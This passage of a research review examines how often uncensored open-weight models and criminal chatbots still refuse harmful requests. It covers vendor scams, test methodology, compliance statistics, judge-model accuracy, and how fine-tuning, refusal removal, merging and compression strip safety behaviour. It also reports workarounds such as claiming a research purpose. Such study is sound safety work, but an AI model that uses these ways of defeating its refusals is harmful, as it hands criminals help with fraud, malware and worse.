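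There is much better evidence of fraud by sellers of FraudGPT. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that the FraudGPT seller gave its researchers a login that didn't work and demanded more money. Forescout later asked a FraudGPT vendor for a demonstration. The vendor refused, and Forescout found signs in the vendor's earlier activity that this was a scammer. Rapid7, however, calls FraudGPT a "staple of the underground economy" and describes buyers using it to run frauds. Several sellers may be using the name, as happened with WormGPT. Talos at least describes its researchers' attempt to get access, whereas Rapid7 does not describe a trial.

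Rapid7 is more sceptical about smaller brands and considers many of them "scam-of-the-month" services. Sellers use the names briefly and replace them after a failure or a takedown. It adds that some of these products really are uncensored, so a disreputable seller's product isn't necessarily fake.

Other buyers received a product that later stopped working. Seven of the Telegram chatbots that Forescout wanted to test appeared abandoned, although "lifetime access" to some had sold for up to $300. By the time of the follow-up study, forum users often told people who asked for WormGPT that such projects were dead. Forescout also reported that advertisements for unrestricted criminal models had nearly disappeared, yet Kriminal, MessiahGPT and Luciferus were openly marketed in 2026. Forescout may have been watching different forums, or the advertisements may have returned later in the year.

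Some sellers let a buyer see an answer before paying. Three sellers each agreed to run one request for Forescout and share at least part of the result. One chatbot found the flaw but proposed an attack that couldn't work, and another misidentified the flaw. The third seller cut the answer off partway through. Such a demonstration is poor evidence about refusals even when the answer is good, because the seller can try several times and show only the best attempt.

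Forums also have procedures for settling disputes. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes how users named the seller of a tool called Apex AI in a forum's arbitration section and complained about the seller's behaviour. The dispute apparently ended in a settlement, and the seller then carried on trading. In an advertisement for Apex AI, which Trellix translated, the seller tells buyers not to expect a finished piece of malware from one request. This warning also gives the seller a reply to customers who complain about bad answers.

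### What a proper test would need

A proper test would use a fixed set of requests, chosen before the researchers see what a service does well. The set would cover several kinds of crime at different levels of seriousness, since a chatbot that writes a scam email may still refuse to help with violence. It would also include subjects the seller claims to forbid, and some harmless requests to reveal faults unrelated to safety. A hundred harmful requests, each sent several times in fresh conversations, would give a reasonably precise compliance rate.

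Researchers would then send the same requests to an ordinary chatbot and, where they can identify it, to the service's backend without the seller's instructions. They would have to run all the tests at about the same time. If a criminal chatbot complied with 70% of requests and its backend alone complied with 30%, the seller's instructions and settings would account for the difference of 40 percentage points. Trend Micro obtained what it believes are Xanthorox's hidden instructions, and ThreatDown obtained Kriminal's, but neither reports making this comparison.

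Graders would not know which system produced each answer. They would sort the answers into refusals, hedges, answers with warnings and full answers, judging content even when the tone was flirtatious or menacing, and would count technical failures separately. Specialists would then check whether the full answers work, running any code on an isolated computer. To estimate uplift, they would also need to find out what the same person could get from a search engine.

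A good report of such tests would state the date, the version of the service, how many requests the researchers sent and the outcome of each, which screenshots can't replace. Some of the testers should also have nothing to sell. Trend Micro's article on Xanthorox recommends the company's own filtering product, and Unit 42's article promotes its AI security assessment, so an alarming result is good advertising for both. But Trend Micro found Xanthorox disappointing, and Forescout, which also sells defences, found criminal chatbots of little use. Commercial interest therefore doesn't determine the result, though it may have more influence on which trials a company publishes and how it words the conclusions.

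Getting access to these services may be the hardest part of testing them. Forescout declined on ethical grounds to pay for premium versions, so it could test only what sellers gave away. Free and paid versions may use different models or restrictions, so results from one may not apply to the other. Paying gives money to criminals and, as Lin and colleagues found, doesn't guarantee a working product. Publishing a detailed table of which service answers which request would also help criminals choose a service. Researchers could avoid that by publishing their methods and overall rates while withholding the results for individual services.

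## How often do uncensored open-weight models still refuse?

Uncensored open-weight models are much easier to study than chatbots that run on a seller's server, because anyone can download them and test them as often as they like. Researchers published two fairly large tests of these models in 2025. In the first, 31% of their responses to harmful requests contained a refusal phrase. In the second, modified models refused about 17% of harmful requests. Both figures are averages across models that behave very differently and requests that range from malware to financial advice.

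### 84 models and 55 requests

To check the labels in their 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models and to a smaller group of safety-tuned ones. They chose five requests at random from each of the 11 categories in a public test set, which its creators based on the uses that companies such as OpenAI and Meta forbid in their policies.

They then measured what they call the response success rate, the share of responses that contain none of 227 phrases typical of refusals. Like any phrase search, this measures compliance only roughly. The phrases come from scripts that people use to delete refusals from training data, so a model trained on the cleaned data might refuse in words that aren't on the list.

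The uncensored models had a response success rate of 69.29%, meaning that 3,201 of the 4,620 responses (55 requests to each of 84 models) contained no refusal phrase. The other 1,419 contained at least one. On average, each model used a refusal phrase in response to about 17 of the 55 requests.

The rate for the safety-tuned models was 23.12%. The paper's text gives 22 as the number of these models, but the percentages in its table don't fit that number. With 22 models, each category would have 110 responses, and the 15.00% reported for adult content would be 16.5 responses. With 28 models, each category would have 140 responses, every percentage in the table would correspond to a whole number of responses, and the total would be 356 out of 1,540, or 23.12%. Perhaps Lin and colleagues counted six models twice because each was the original of more than one tested model. The discrepancy hardly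 affects the main result, a gap of about 46 percentage points between the two groups.

The 84 uncensored models do not represent what people download. Lin and colleagues randomly chose 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, 48 in all, then added the models these were made from. The other 36 must therefore be original models that were already uncensored. Many uncensored models are copies of others, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Such copies make up three-quarters of the 11,598 uncensored models in the survey but only a quarter of the 48. The sample also includes both copies and their originals, which tend to behave alike, so it provides less independent evidence than 84 unrelated models would.

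### 20 modified models and about 50 requests

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared 20 modified models with five unmodified ones. A program selected the 20 from 8,608 listings on a public hosting site, favouring large and recent models and covering the main model families. An AI model drafted the test requests, and Sokhansanj checked and edited them. He avoided well-known test sets because the people who remove safety tuning may have used them in training, which would make their models look more compliant than they are.

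The paper gives the number of requests as 50, but its appendix lists 49. The correct number is probably 49, because one unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, which matches 19 out of 49 but would be 19.5 out of 50.

Of the 49 requests, 23 concern things China regulates and 14 concern things the European Union regulates. Some of the 23 ask for political criticism that is legal in most other countries. The compliance rate in this study therefore measures how often the models produce material that some government restricts, and only part of that material would help anyone commit a serious crime.

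Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, and nonsense and technical errors as non-compliance. GPT-5 sorted the responses, and on a sample of 300, its compliant or non-compliant labels matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of cases.

On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Another 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, which leaves refusals at about 17%, or one request in six. The unmodified models returned no errors.

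One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of requests, which raised the group's average considerably. The other four averaged about 14%. Li and colleagues found a compliance rate of 21% for mainstream models, and Lin and colleagues found 23% for safety-tuned models, so in all three studies, ordinary models complied with around one harmful request in five. The agreement is partly luck, since the studies used different requests and counting rules.

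In both 2025 tests, the reported percentages are consistent with one response per request, but someone who gets a refusal can ask again. If a model refused 17% of requests at random, it would refuse the same request twice in a row about 3% of the time, whereas if it always refused the same 17%, asking again would not help. Real models are probably somewhere in between, and one response per request isn't enough to tell where.

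### Requests that still meet a refusal

Refusals in Lin and colleagues' test were very unevenly spread. The table gives the share of responses without a refusal phrase for each category, and the number out of 420 responses from uncensored models that contained one.

| Kind of request | Uncensored models, no refusal phrase | Safety-tuned models, no refusal phrase | Uncensored models' responses with a refusal phrase |
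|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89.05% | 30.00% | 46 |
| Political campaigning | 81.43% | 22.14% | 78 |
| Economic harm | 80.48% | 21.43% | 82 |
| Fraud and deception | 78.57% | 25.00% | 90 |
| Illegal activity | 76.90% | 23.57% | 97 |
| Privacy violation | 76.19% | 32.14% | 100 |
| Physical harm | 67.62% | 22.14% | 136 |
| Child abuse | 66.19% | 20.71% | 142 |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53.33% | 19.29% | 196 |
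| Tailored financial advice | 52.62% | 22.86% | 199 |
| Adult content | 39.76% | 15.00% | 253 |

Adult content, financial advice and hate make up 27% of the requests but 46% of the responses with a refusal phrase (648 of 1,419). Excluding these categories raises the share of responses without a refusal phrase from 69% to 77%, close to the 80% compliance rate in Sokhansanj's study. The choice of requests may therefore explain part of the difference between the two studies.

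The result for adult content is odd, because explicit role-play is the most common specific purpose stated by makers of uncensored models. Safety-tuned models also complied least often in this category, so language models may be especially inclined to decline the five requests used. The result for financial advice may simply reflect models that disclaim being a financial adviser and then give the advice anyway, since such a disclaimer could easily include one of the 227 phrases.

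More worryingly, 66% of responses to requests about child abuse contained no refusal phrase, only slightly below the overall average of 69%. Whatever makes these models less likely to refuse evidently affects this subject too. One might have expected refusals to survive best here, since few people who want an uncensored model would openly want it to answer such requests.

Each percentage in the table comes from only five requests, however many models answered them. If almost every model refused one of the five, the category could score little above 80%. Small differences, such as the one between physical harm and child abuse, may therefore reflect the wording of the requests more than their subjects. The difference between malware and adult content is probably too large to result from wording alone, although another five requests in each category could narrow it considerably.

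Sokhansanj found a somewhat similar pattern. Compliance rose in every category after modification, but least for requests involving bias, such as those for discriminatory hiring practices. His explanation is that people who remove safety tuning care less about permitting biased content and choose their training examples accordingly. The scoring may also contribute, because some requests call for an explanation of a false claim about a group of people, and a model that disputes the claim would count as non-compliant even though it did not refuse to discuss the subject.

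A model's training data clearly affects how often it refuses. Lin and colleagues also tested a chatbot made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 hateful requests, while two safety-tuned models refused over 90% of them. The uncensored models in the main test, mostly made for other purposes, used a refusal phrase in nearly half their responses to requests about hate, insults and violence.

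In Sokhansanj's study, average compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from about zero in unmodified models to over 75% in modified ones. These requests are the most relevant to ordinary crime, but the study had only three of them among its 49 requests, so the five unmodified models gave only 15 responses. Even if none of those complied, that would rule out only compliance rates above about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The modified models gave 60 responses, which is enough to show that the increase was large.

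Together, the two studies suggest that uncensored models' remaining refusals do little to prevent their use for fraud and malware. A model that declines to write a sexual story or a racist essay might still write a phishing email.

Sokhansanj also looked at whether compliance varied with the original model's country of origin. Modified versions of Western models complied more often with the requests about Chinese rules than with those about EU rules. Modified versions of one Chinese company's models did the reverse, complying with 74% of the Chinese requests and 80% of the EU ones. It seems plausible that refusals survive best on the topics where the original developer trained them hardest, and developers probably pay most attention to their own country's laws. But only two of the 20 modified models were based on that company's models, and versions of another Chinese company's models showed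 no such difference.

### Differences between models

The averages are of limited use for predicting what a particular model will do. In Lin and colleagues' test, one model used a refusal phrase in four of its 55 responses and another in 23, though the survey counts both as uncensored. The second was a blend of two other models, and its refusal rate fell between theirs.

The compliance rates of the 20 modified models in Sokhansanj's study had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so a typical model was roughly that far from the average. The most compliant model answered nearly everything in full. Modification raised the average but barely reduced the spread, since the unmodified models had a standard deviation of 12.0 points.

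Model size did not explain the differences in compliance. Some modified models with about 14 billion weights complied at least as often as models several times larger. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a separate study of 24 open models, which also found that how easily a model lost its refusals did not depend on its size. The best predictors in that study were the model's safety training and internal design.

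However, all 20 models that Sokhansanj tested had at least about 14 billion weights. The most common size among the 8,608 listings was about 8 billion, which suits an ordinary gaming computer, so the result doesn't directly cover the models that people most often publish. Size may also affect the quality of an answer even when it doesn't affect whether the model gives one.

The strictness of the original model also didn't reliably predict how often its modified versions refused. Modified versions of one well-known family were among the least compliant, and Sokhansanj suggests that strong safety tuning in the original might be responsible. But the original models of another family refused more often than those of the first, and some of their modified versions were among the most compliant in the study. He concludes that the results are largely idiosyncratic, which seems fair with only 20 models.

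Both studies also give every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. In Lin and colleagues' collection of 11,598 models, the most downloaded one accounts for about 11% of all downloads, and most of the others have very few. An average weighted by downloads would be closer to what users experience, but still imperfect, because people download some models they never use and download others several times.

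### A vendor's figure of 2.2%

One company that sells access to uncensored models reports a much lower refusal rate than either study. According to 10a Labs, the company commissioned a modified version of an open-weight model that "reportedly" refuses 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs does not describe the test that produced the company's figure.

The figure could be true, because it describes a single model that a company paid to have made as compliant as possible, and the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's study answered almost everything. The averages of 17% and 31% include hobby projects that vary widely in quality, so a professionally made model ought to be more compliant than average.

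But a refusal rate means little unless we know what the requests were. A model that refused 17% of harmful requests and no harmless ones would refuse only 2.2% of all requests in a test where 13% were harmful. The vendor calls its measure a "censorship" refusal rate, which might cover rude jokes and political opinions as well as crime. To compare this model with the ones in the 2025 studies, a buyer would have to send it the same requests.

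### Tests of newer models

The 2025 averages cover models that Lin and colleagues collected up to July and Sokhansanj up to September, and the supply has changed since. An automated tool for removing refusals came into wide use that November. 10a Labs found that the tool was used to make 54% of new uncensored models in the first quarter of 2026, not counting compressed copies. The number of such models published each month rose from about 89 before the tool appeared to about 338 afterwards.

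A test from April 2026 suggests that models made this way may refuse very little. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the security company Alice modified six models and sent them 110 requests about biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The modified models answered 96% to 100% of the requests, while the originals consistently refused. One model that had originally refused every request answered all of them after it was modified.

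These rates are well above the 2025 averages, even though many of the requests stated a criminal purpose outright, which should make a refusal more likely. But Alice's requests left out adult content, financial advice and bias, where refusals were most common in 2025. The company also modified the models itself, so its sample contained no failed or unfinished hobby projects. Orr's article doesn't explain how the company decided that a response complied, and Alice sells protection against harmful AI output.

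Young's study, published in November 2026, is more careful, and its results are less clear-cut. The developer of one method for removing refusals had reported that an older kind of method was increasingly failing on new models. Young tested this on five pairs of open-weight models, each with an older and a newer release, and removed refusals from both under the same limits on effort and side effects. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests.

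Young compared older and newer models in five pairs, using two classes of removal method. With one class, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. With the other, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Young also repeated some of the removals to see how much the results varied by chance, and only one of the ten differences was clearly larger than that variation. The results therefore show no general trend towards newer models being harder to modify, although some newer models do keep a good deal of their refusal after removal.

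In one case, a model modified to remove refusals refused more often than the original. Someone who published such a model as "uncensored" would be mistaken, and a user might discover this only after downloading it. A person with more time, or less concern about damaging the model's other abilities, might remove refusals that remained in Young's study.

The choice of requests could even reverse a result. In one pair of models, the newer one appeared to keep more of its refusals under one class of method, but the whole increase came from requests for malicious code. On the public test sets, the newer model kept fewer. Modified models may therefore not always refuse malware requests least often, although the 2025 figures might suggest that they do.

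*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, refused less than ordinary instruction-following models before any modification. Depending on the method, modification lowered refusal rates by 62% to 74% for the ordinary models and by 29% to 45% for the reasoning models.

If an ordinary model refused 90% of harmful requests and modification lowered that rate by 74%, it would still refuse about 23%, or about 16% if the reported decreases are in percentage points. Both results would be consistent with the 2025 averages but not with Alice's near-total compliance. The smaller decrease for reasoning models doesn't mean that they are safer after modification, since they refused less often before it.

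Other new models start out stricter. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an unmodified open-weight model, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models its developers compared. The rate was 94.7% for clearly harmful requests and 83.4% for ambiguous ones. The scoring was strict, and an answer counted as a failure even if it left out the dangerous details. Some of the tests were conversations of several turns, in which a user can keep pressing.

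Beam's developers ran these tests themselves, and the best model they compared is not typical. Still, if other developers make similar progress, the gap between original and modified models could widen even if modified models refuse as often as in 2025. A study that reports only this gap would then make it look as if modification had become more effective, even though only the original models had changed.

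## Do they hedge or warn when they do answer?

Suppose the model tuned to refuse pancake recipes replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't encourage anyone to make pancakes. That said, mix flour, eggs and milk, then fry the batter in butter." A search for refusal phrases would find "I'm sorry" and count the reply as a refusal, although it contains the recipe. A yes-or-no count based on the content would correctly record that the model complied, but would not record the warning.

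Answers like this are common enough to change a study's results. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested 27 models with almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist activity. It classed 57% of the responses as full refusals and another 15% as "hedged compliance", in which the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. "Hedged" here means that the answer carried a warning, not that it was vague or partial. A search for refusal phrases might have counted both groups as refusals, giving a refusal rate of 72%. Only two of the 27 models had lost their safety tuning, so these figures mostly describe ordinary models.

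### Judges that read the whole answer

The usual alternative to a phrase search is a judge model, a language model instructed to grade another model's responses. A judge can grade the whole response, so an apology at the start need not decide the result, but the judge has to distinguish a caveat from a refusal. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a moderation tool whose data include invented conversations made for this or a similar purpose. In some of them, the assistant warns about a harmful meaning the user's words could have, then helps with the harmless request the user actually made.

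Judges vary a lot in quality. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj compared five of them on 300 randomly chosen responses that he had labelled himself. His six categories include partial compliance for vague or limited answers and full compliance for complete ones, as well as refusals, nonsense and technical errors. He measured how often each judge chose the same category as he did, and how often it at least agreed with him about whether the model had complied.

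| Judge model | Same category | Same yes-or-no result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

The weakest judge disagreed with Sokhansanj about compliance in 95 of the 300 responses. A study that relied on that judge could report a badly wrong compliance rate, unless its mistakes in the two directions cancelled out.

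The better judges mostly made errors on distinctions finer than whether a model had complied. Claude 4.5 Sonnet classified 44 responses differently from Sokhansanj, but in 36 of those cases it agreed with him about compliance. A study can therefore measure compliance quite well and still give an unreliable estimate of how often models hedge.

GPT-5 matched Sokhansanj's category in 298 of the 300 cases, so he used it for the published results. That is remarkably high agreement for a judgement as subjective as whether an answer is vague, and two people might well agree less often. With only one human annotator, the test can't measure how much people would disagree. The article also doesn't say whether he labelled the responses before seeing GPT-5's labels, which could have influenced him.

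### Harmful answers that contain refusal phrases

Lin and colleagues searched each response for 227 refusal phrases and also had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B score it for harmfulness from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), so the two methods can be compared on the same responses. The uncensored models averaged 4.24 from GPT-4o and 4.18 from Llama, and the safety-tuned models averaged 1.94 and 1.76.

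The two methods give very different results for requests for hate, insults and violence. Only 53.33% of the uncensored models' responses were free of refusal phrases, yet GPT-4o gave the responses an average score of 4.47. If every response with a refusal phrase had been a real refusal, scoring 1, the average could not have been higher than 3.13, even if all the others had scored 5. Many of the responses with refusal phrases must therefore have been harmful.

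We can work out how harmful they must have been at a minimum. Let $A$ be the average score of all the responses and $q$ the share that contain a refusal phrase. The remaining responses can score at most 5 each, so those with a refusal phrase must average at least

$$5 - \frac{5 - A}{q}$$

For hate, $A$ is 4.47 and $q$ is 0.467, which gives a minimum of about 3.9. The next table shows the result for some other categories, using GPT-4o's scores.

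| Kind of request | Responses with a refusal phrase | Average score, all responses | Lowest possible average, responses with a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, insults and violence | 47% | 4.47 | 3.9 |
| Adult content | 60% | 3.79 | 3.0 |
| Fraud and deception | 21% | 4.47 | 2.5 |
| Tailored financial advice | 47% | 3.56 | 2.0 |
| Malware | 11% | 4.64 | 1.7 |
| Child abuse | 34% | 3.83 | 1.5 |
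| Physical harm | 32% | 3.77 | 1.2 |
| All 11 categories | 31% | 4.24 | 2.5 |

For physical harm and child abuse, nearly all the responses with a refusal phrase could have been real refusals. That is impossible for hate, where at least two in five such responses must have scored 4 or 5 if the judge gave whole-number scores. The true share scoring 4 or 5 could be higher in every category, because the calculation assumes that all responses without a refusal phrase were as harmful as possible.

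The obvious explanation is that the models attached warnings or apologies to harmful answers. A model might say that it doesn't endorse racism and then write the racist speech it was asked for. If so, the phrase search overstates how often uncensored models refuse, and what looks like surviving safety behaviour is often only a disclaimer.

But the search may also have matched phrases by mistake. One of the 227 phrases is "harmful to human beings", which could easily appear in a hateful essay as a description of the people it attacks. That would explain why hate stands out. A phrase such as "As an AI language model, I cannot" seems less likely to appear in a response by accident.

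In a smaller check in the same paper, Lin and colleagues searched samples of 500 responses from ten collections of training data. Two collections of toxic material averaged 96.5 responses with a refusal phrase, while seven ordinary ones averaged 58. This difference is consistent with both explanations. The toxic examples may often have come with disclaimers, or toxic writing may contain more of the listed phrases.

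The judges may also have scored some responses wrongly. A judge might give a high score to a response that describes a prejudice in order to reject it, because the subject is offensive. Llama 3.3 70B did worst in Sokhansanj's test, although that was a different task. GPT-4o, which was not in that test, scored the hate responses slightly higher than Llama did (4.47 against 4.35). This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both judges could have made the same mistake.

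The calculation also depends on the averages covering every response. The paper describes a score for each response, which suggests that they do. If the averages left out responses with a refusal phrase, they would not measure how harmful those responses were.

One model provides better evidence that warnings accompany harmful answers. It used a refusal phrase in 23 of its 55 responses, yet both judges gave it an average of 4.65. The same calculation shows that those 23 responses must have averaged about 4.2 or more. The test had only five requests about hate, so hateful language that happened to match the list of refusal phrases can't explain most of the 23. This model probably warned or apologised and then answered anyway.

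For the other models, averages can't distinguish between the explanations. Someone would have to read the 196 hate responses that contain a refusal phrase and note how each phrase is used. Lin and colleagues plan to release the responses after their paper is accepted, which would make this fairly easy.

A model can comply with harmful requests and still get a low harmfulness score. The chatbot fine-tuned on Hitler's words answered nearly every hateful request, but GPT-4o gave it an average harmfulness score of just 3.86. The chatbot is very small, with about 410 million weights, so its writing may have been too poor to earn high scores.

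### Disclaimers and partial answers in modified models

Little research directly examines the disclaimers, moralising and safety advice that remain after someone removes a model's safety tuning. The larger studies measure refusal and compliance, and cover warnings only indirectly.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports an average compliance rate of 80.0%, which combines partial and full compliance, so the share of requests that received a complete answer must be lower. Its scheme for classifying responses also has no category for warnings, so complete instructions that end with a paragraph of moral disapproval would presumably count as full compliance.

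*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a Combating Terrorism Center article by Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, covers the 27-model benchmark. The two modified models in the benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Similarly, the article doesn't report how many of these answers came with a warning, so even the model that complied with every request could have included one each time.

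Failure First's *The Partial Verdict Epidemic* is one of the few sources with a figure for partial answers from modified models. It reports that judges gave a "partial" verdict to 76.2% of results from larger models whose refusals had been removed, compared with 29.9% of all results. If that is right, the compliance rate of these larger models depends heavily on how a researcher treats partial answers. It would be at least 76% if they count as compliance and at most 24% if they don't.

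However, this is weak evidence. The published summary gives no author, date or method, and it advertises the group's commercial services. It also doesn't define "partial", which could mean a deliberately vague answer, a complete answer with a disclaimer, or an answer left incomplete because the model didn't know enough. Only the first two would be signs that safety tuning had survived.

Alice, the security company that modified six models itself, gives the opposite impression, writing that the models replied "enthusiastically" to nearly all the harmful requests. "Enthusiastically" is the company's impression of the tone, not a measurement. Both accounts could be true, since a partial answer can still be enthusiastic.

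Ordinary models often omit warnings too, so a missing warning doesn't necessarily mean that a model has been modified. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) examined hateful text from PaLM 2, a Google model that nobody had uncensored. In a sample of 300 outputs that used words such as "exterminated" and "gassed", 15.3% included a disclaimer or criticism, 4.3% attributed the hateful views to some other group, and the remaining 80.3% had no disclaimer.

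To measure how modification affects warnings, a researcher would therefore also have to count the warnings in the original model's answers. The original refuses most harmful requests, so there are few answers to compare. The fairest comparison would use only the requests that both versions answer, and these would probably be the milder ones.

Models fine-tuned on cleaned data may give fewer warnings, because the scripts that people use to clean the data search for moral remarks, such as "adhere to ethical guidelines", as well as refusals. Deleting every example that contains such a phrase removes many of the lectures along with the refusals. In the one cleaned collection that Lin and colleagues checked, none of the 500 sampled responses contained a listed phrase.

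### Warnings and the people who read them

A warning probably does very little to stop someone who has already decided to commit a crime, because they can skip it and read the harmful content. Even an outright refusal may not stop a persistent user, as Forescout found with some commercial models. Some warnings could help a criminal by showing where a dangerous procedure requires care.

A user can also avoid some refusals by lying about their purpose, which takes only a sentence. In tests published by the Combating Terrorism Center, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to research, even though the technical content of the request stayed the same.

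Unlike a warning, a hedge withholds information. A vague answer about pancakes leaves the user without a recipe, at least until they ask for the quantities. If the model then gives them, the hedge has delayed the user by only a few seconds. Tech Against Terrorism graded only one response to each request, so its figures don't show how models respond to follow-up questions.

Warnings seem more likely to matter to people who are curious, angry or undecided. They might not know that what they are asking about is illegal, or might half hope for a reason not to go ahead. Hadley makes a related point about people who are radicalising themselves, writing that a model can "dissolve a hesitation" or make them feel that somebody is taking the plan seriously, and that small nudges add up over a long conversation. If so, a model that warns such people may be safer for them than one that encourages them,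 even if both give the same information.

This is plausible, but Hadley gives no data on how users respond to warnings. A lecture might instead irritate an undecided person enough to make them look for a model that answers without one.

Compliance rates can't show whether a warning changes what readers do, because they only measure what models write. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people the same answer with or without a warning and recording whether they go ahead with the activity. Doing this with people who are considering a serious crime would be unethical, but the experiment could cover legal risks such as gambling or extreme dieting.

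## What does each kind of modification do to safety behaviour?

The refusals and warnings that remain in an uncensored model depend partly on how it was made. Almost all such models come from fine-tuning, refusal removal, merging or compression. Lin and colleagues surveyed models published up to July 2025 and found 8,647 uncensored models that were compressed copies, 1,620 that came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging and 548 from refusal removal. Refusal removal has become much more common since then.

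### What each method changes

Fine-tuning makes a model's responses more like a set of new examples. Makers of uncensored models use examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests, or ordinary examples from which they have deleted the refusals. Among the models whose training data Lin and colleagues could identify, 454 had learned from harmful examples and 183 from examples with the refusals deleted.

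Fine-tuning a model on even harmless examples can weaken its refusals. Qi and colleagues discovered this in 2023 when they fine-tuned one chat model from OpenAI and one from Meta on general-purpose questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average (described in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). A company that adapts a model to its own work could therefore weaken the model's refusals without intending to.

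Later work mostly confirms this but makes the size of the effect less certain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two newer models, though less than training on harmful examples did. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary datasets, repeating each run five times. Compliance with harmful requests rose every time, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across runs that used the same data and settings and differed only by chance.

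In another test, Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, and compliance rose much less. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from new content or a new style rather than from further training itself. These results are open to doubt because the paper calls its models instruction-tuned but links to what appear to be base versions. If those were the models tested, the refusals they lost were imitated rather than learned through safety tuning.

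Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken refusals. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, trained five chat models on a general dataset in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 90% to 94%. Perhaps even that small a share of refusals is enough to keep models refusing. But the test used plainly harmful requests, so it could have missed a drop in refusals of subtler ones.

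Refusal removal edits a model's weights to stop it refusing, without teaching it new answers. As a model processes a request, it computes many numbers, and researchers can find patterns in them, called features, that accompany particular behaviours. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on one feature. Suppressing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The edit prevents the model from producing this feature.

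*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) has since reported that a family of related patterns, spanning up to five dimensions, can control refusal. *Minionese* also describes evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. Even when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal, the model's internal numbers may still mark the request as harmful. A model that answers every harmful request may therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

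Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. People often merge an uncensored model with another that is better at reasoning or storytelling. *Model merging and safety alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues) found that popular merging methods pass on poor safety behaviour along with the skills that people want.

A merged model can also keep most of the refusals of one of the models it was made from. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of a small model to refuse harmful requests and another to rate how harmful medical requests were. On requests designed to get past refusals, the refusing copy refused 88% and the rating copy less than 1%. Four ways of merging the two gave refusal rates of 81% to 85%, compared with the roughly 44% expected if merging averaged their behaviour. The merged models could barely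 rate harm.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal training, which had changed the weights four to five times as much as the other training. When they retrained the refusing copy on far fewer examples, the merged models refused 29% to 69% of the requests. A merged model may therefore resemble the parent whose weights changed more in training, although this experiment used only one model with about a billion weights.

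Compression stores the weights less precisely. It isn't meant to change behaviour, but *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that it can weaken or strengthen refusal. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 compressed versions of six small models. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. Milder compression usually changed refusal rates by less than three points. The internal refusal feature was almost intact in every version that Kadadekar checked, including some that had lost most of their refusals.

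### The methods compared

The 2025 test by Lin and colleagues also allows a comparison by method, because it covered 12 uncensored models of each kind and the models they were made from. The table gives the share of responses with no refusal phrase and the average harmfulness score assigned by GPT-4o, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | No refusal phrase, before | No refusal phrase, after | Harmfulness, before | Harmfulness, after |
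|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.61% | 77.58% | 1.71 | 4.43 |
| Refusal removal | 12.51% | 68.03% | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| Merging | 62.46% | 65.82% | 3.83 | 4.03 |
| Compression | 71.90% | 68.11% | 4.47 | 4.39 |

The starting figures for merging and compression are high because most of the models were already uncensored. People who want a small uncensored model usually compress one that someone else has made, and people who merge models usually include at least one that is uncensored. The small changes in the last two rows therefore show that merging and compression largely preserve the behaviour of uncensored models. They are not evidence of what either method does to a safety-tuned model, and Kadadekar's results suggest that compressing one can remove many of its refusals.

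Fine-tuning produced a change of 57 percentage points, and refusal removal a change of 56. The fine-tuned models ended up almost ten points higher, but this is weak evidence that fine-tuning works better. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error, and if their models varied as much as the 20 that Sokhansanj tested, two groups of 12 could easily differ by nine points by chance. The two groups also came from different original models, and probably from makers of varying skill.

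### Why some refusals remain

Some of the remaining responses counted as refusals contained a refusal phrase but were harmful answers. The reported average harmfulness score for each group of models limits how many real refusals the group can have given. That number would be highest if the judges gave every outright refusal a 1 and every other response a 5.

| Method | Responses with a refusal phrase | Most that can be outright refusals, GPT-4o's scores | Most that can be outright refusals, Llama's scores |
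|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22% | 14% | 15% |
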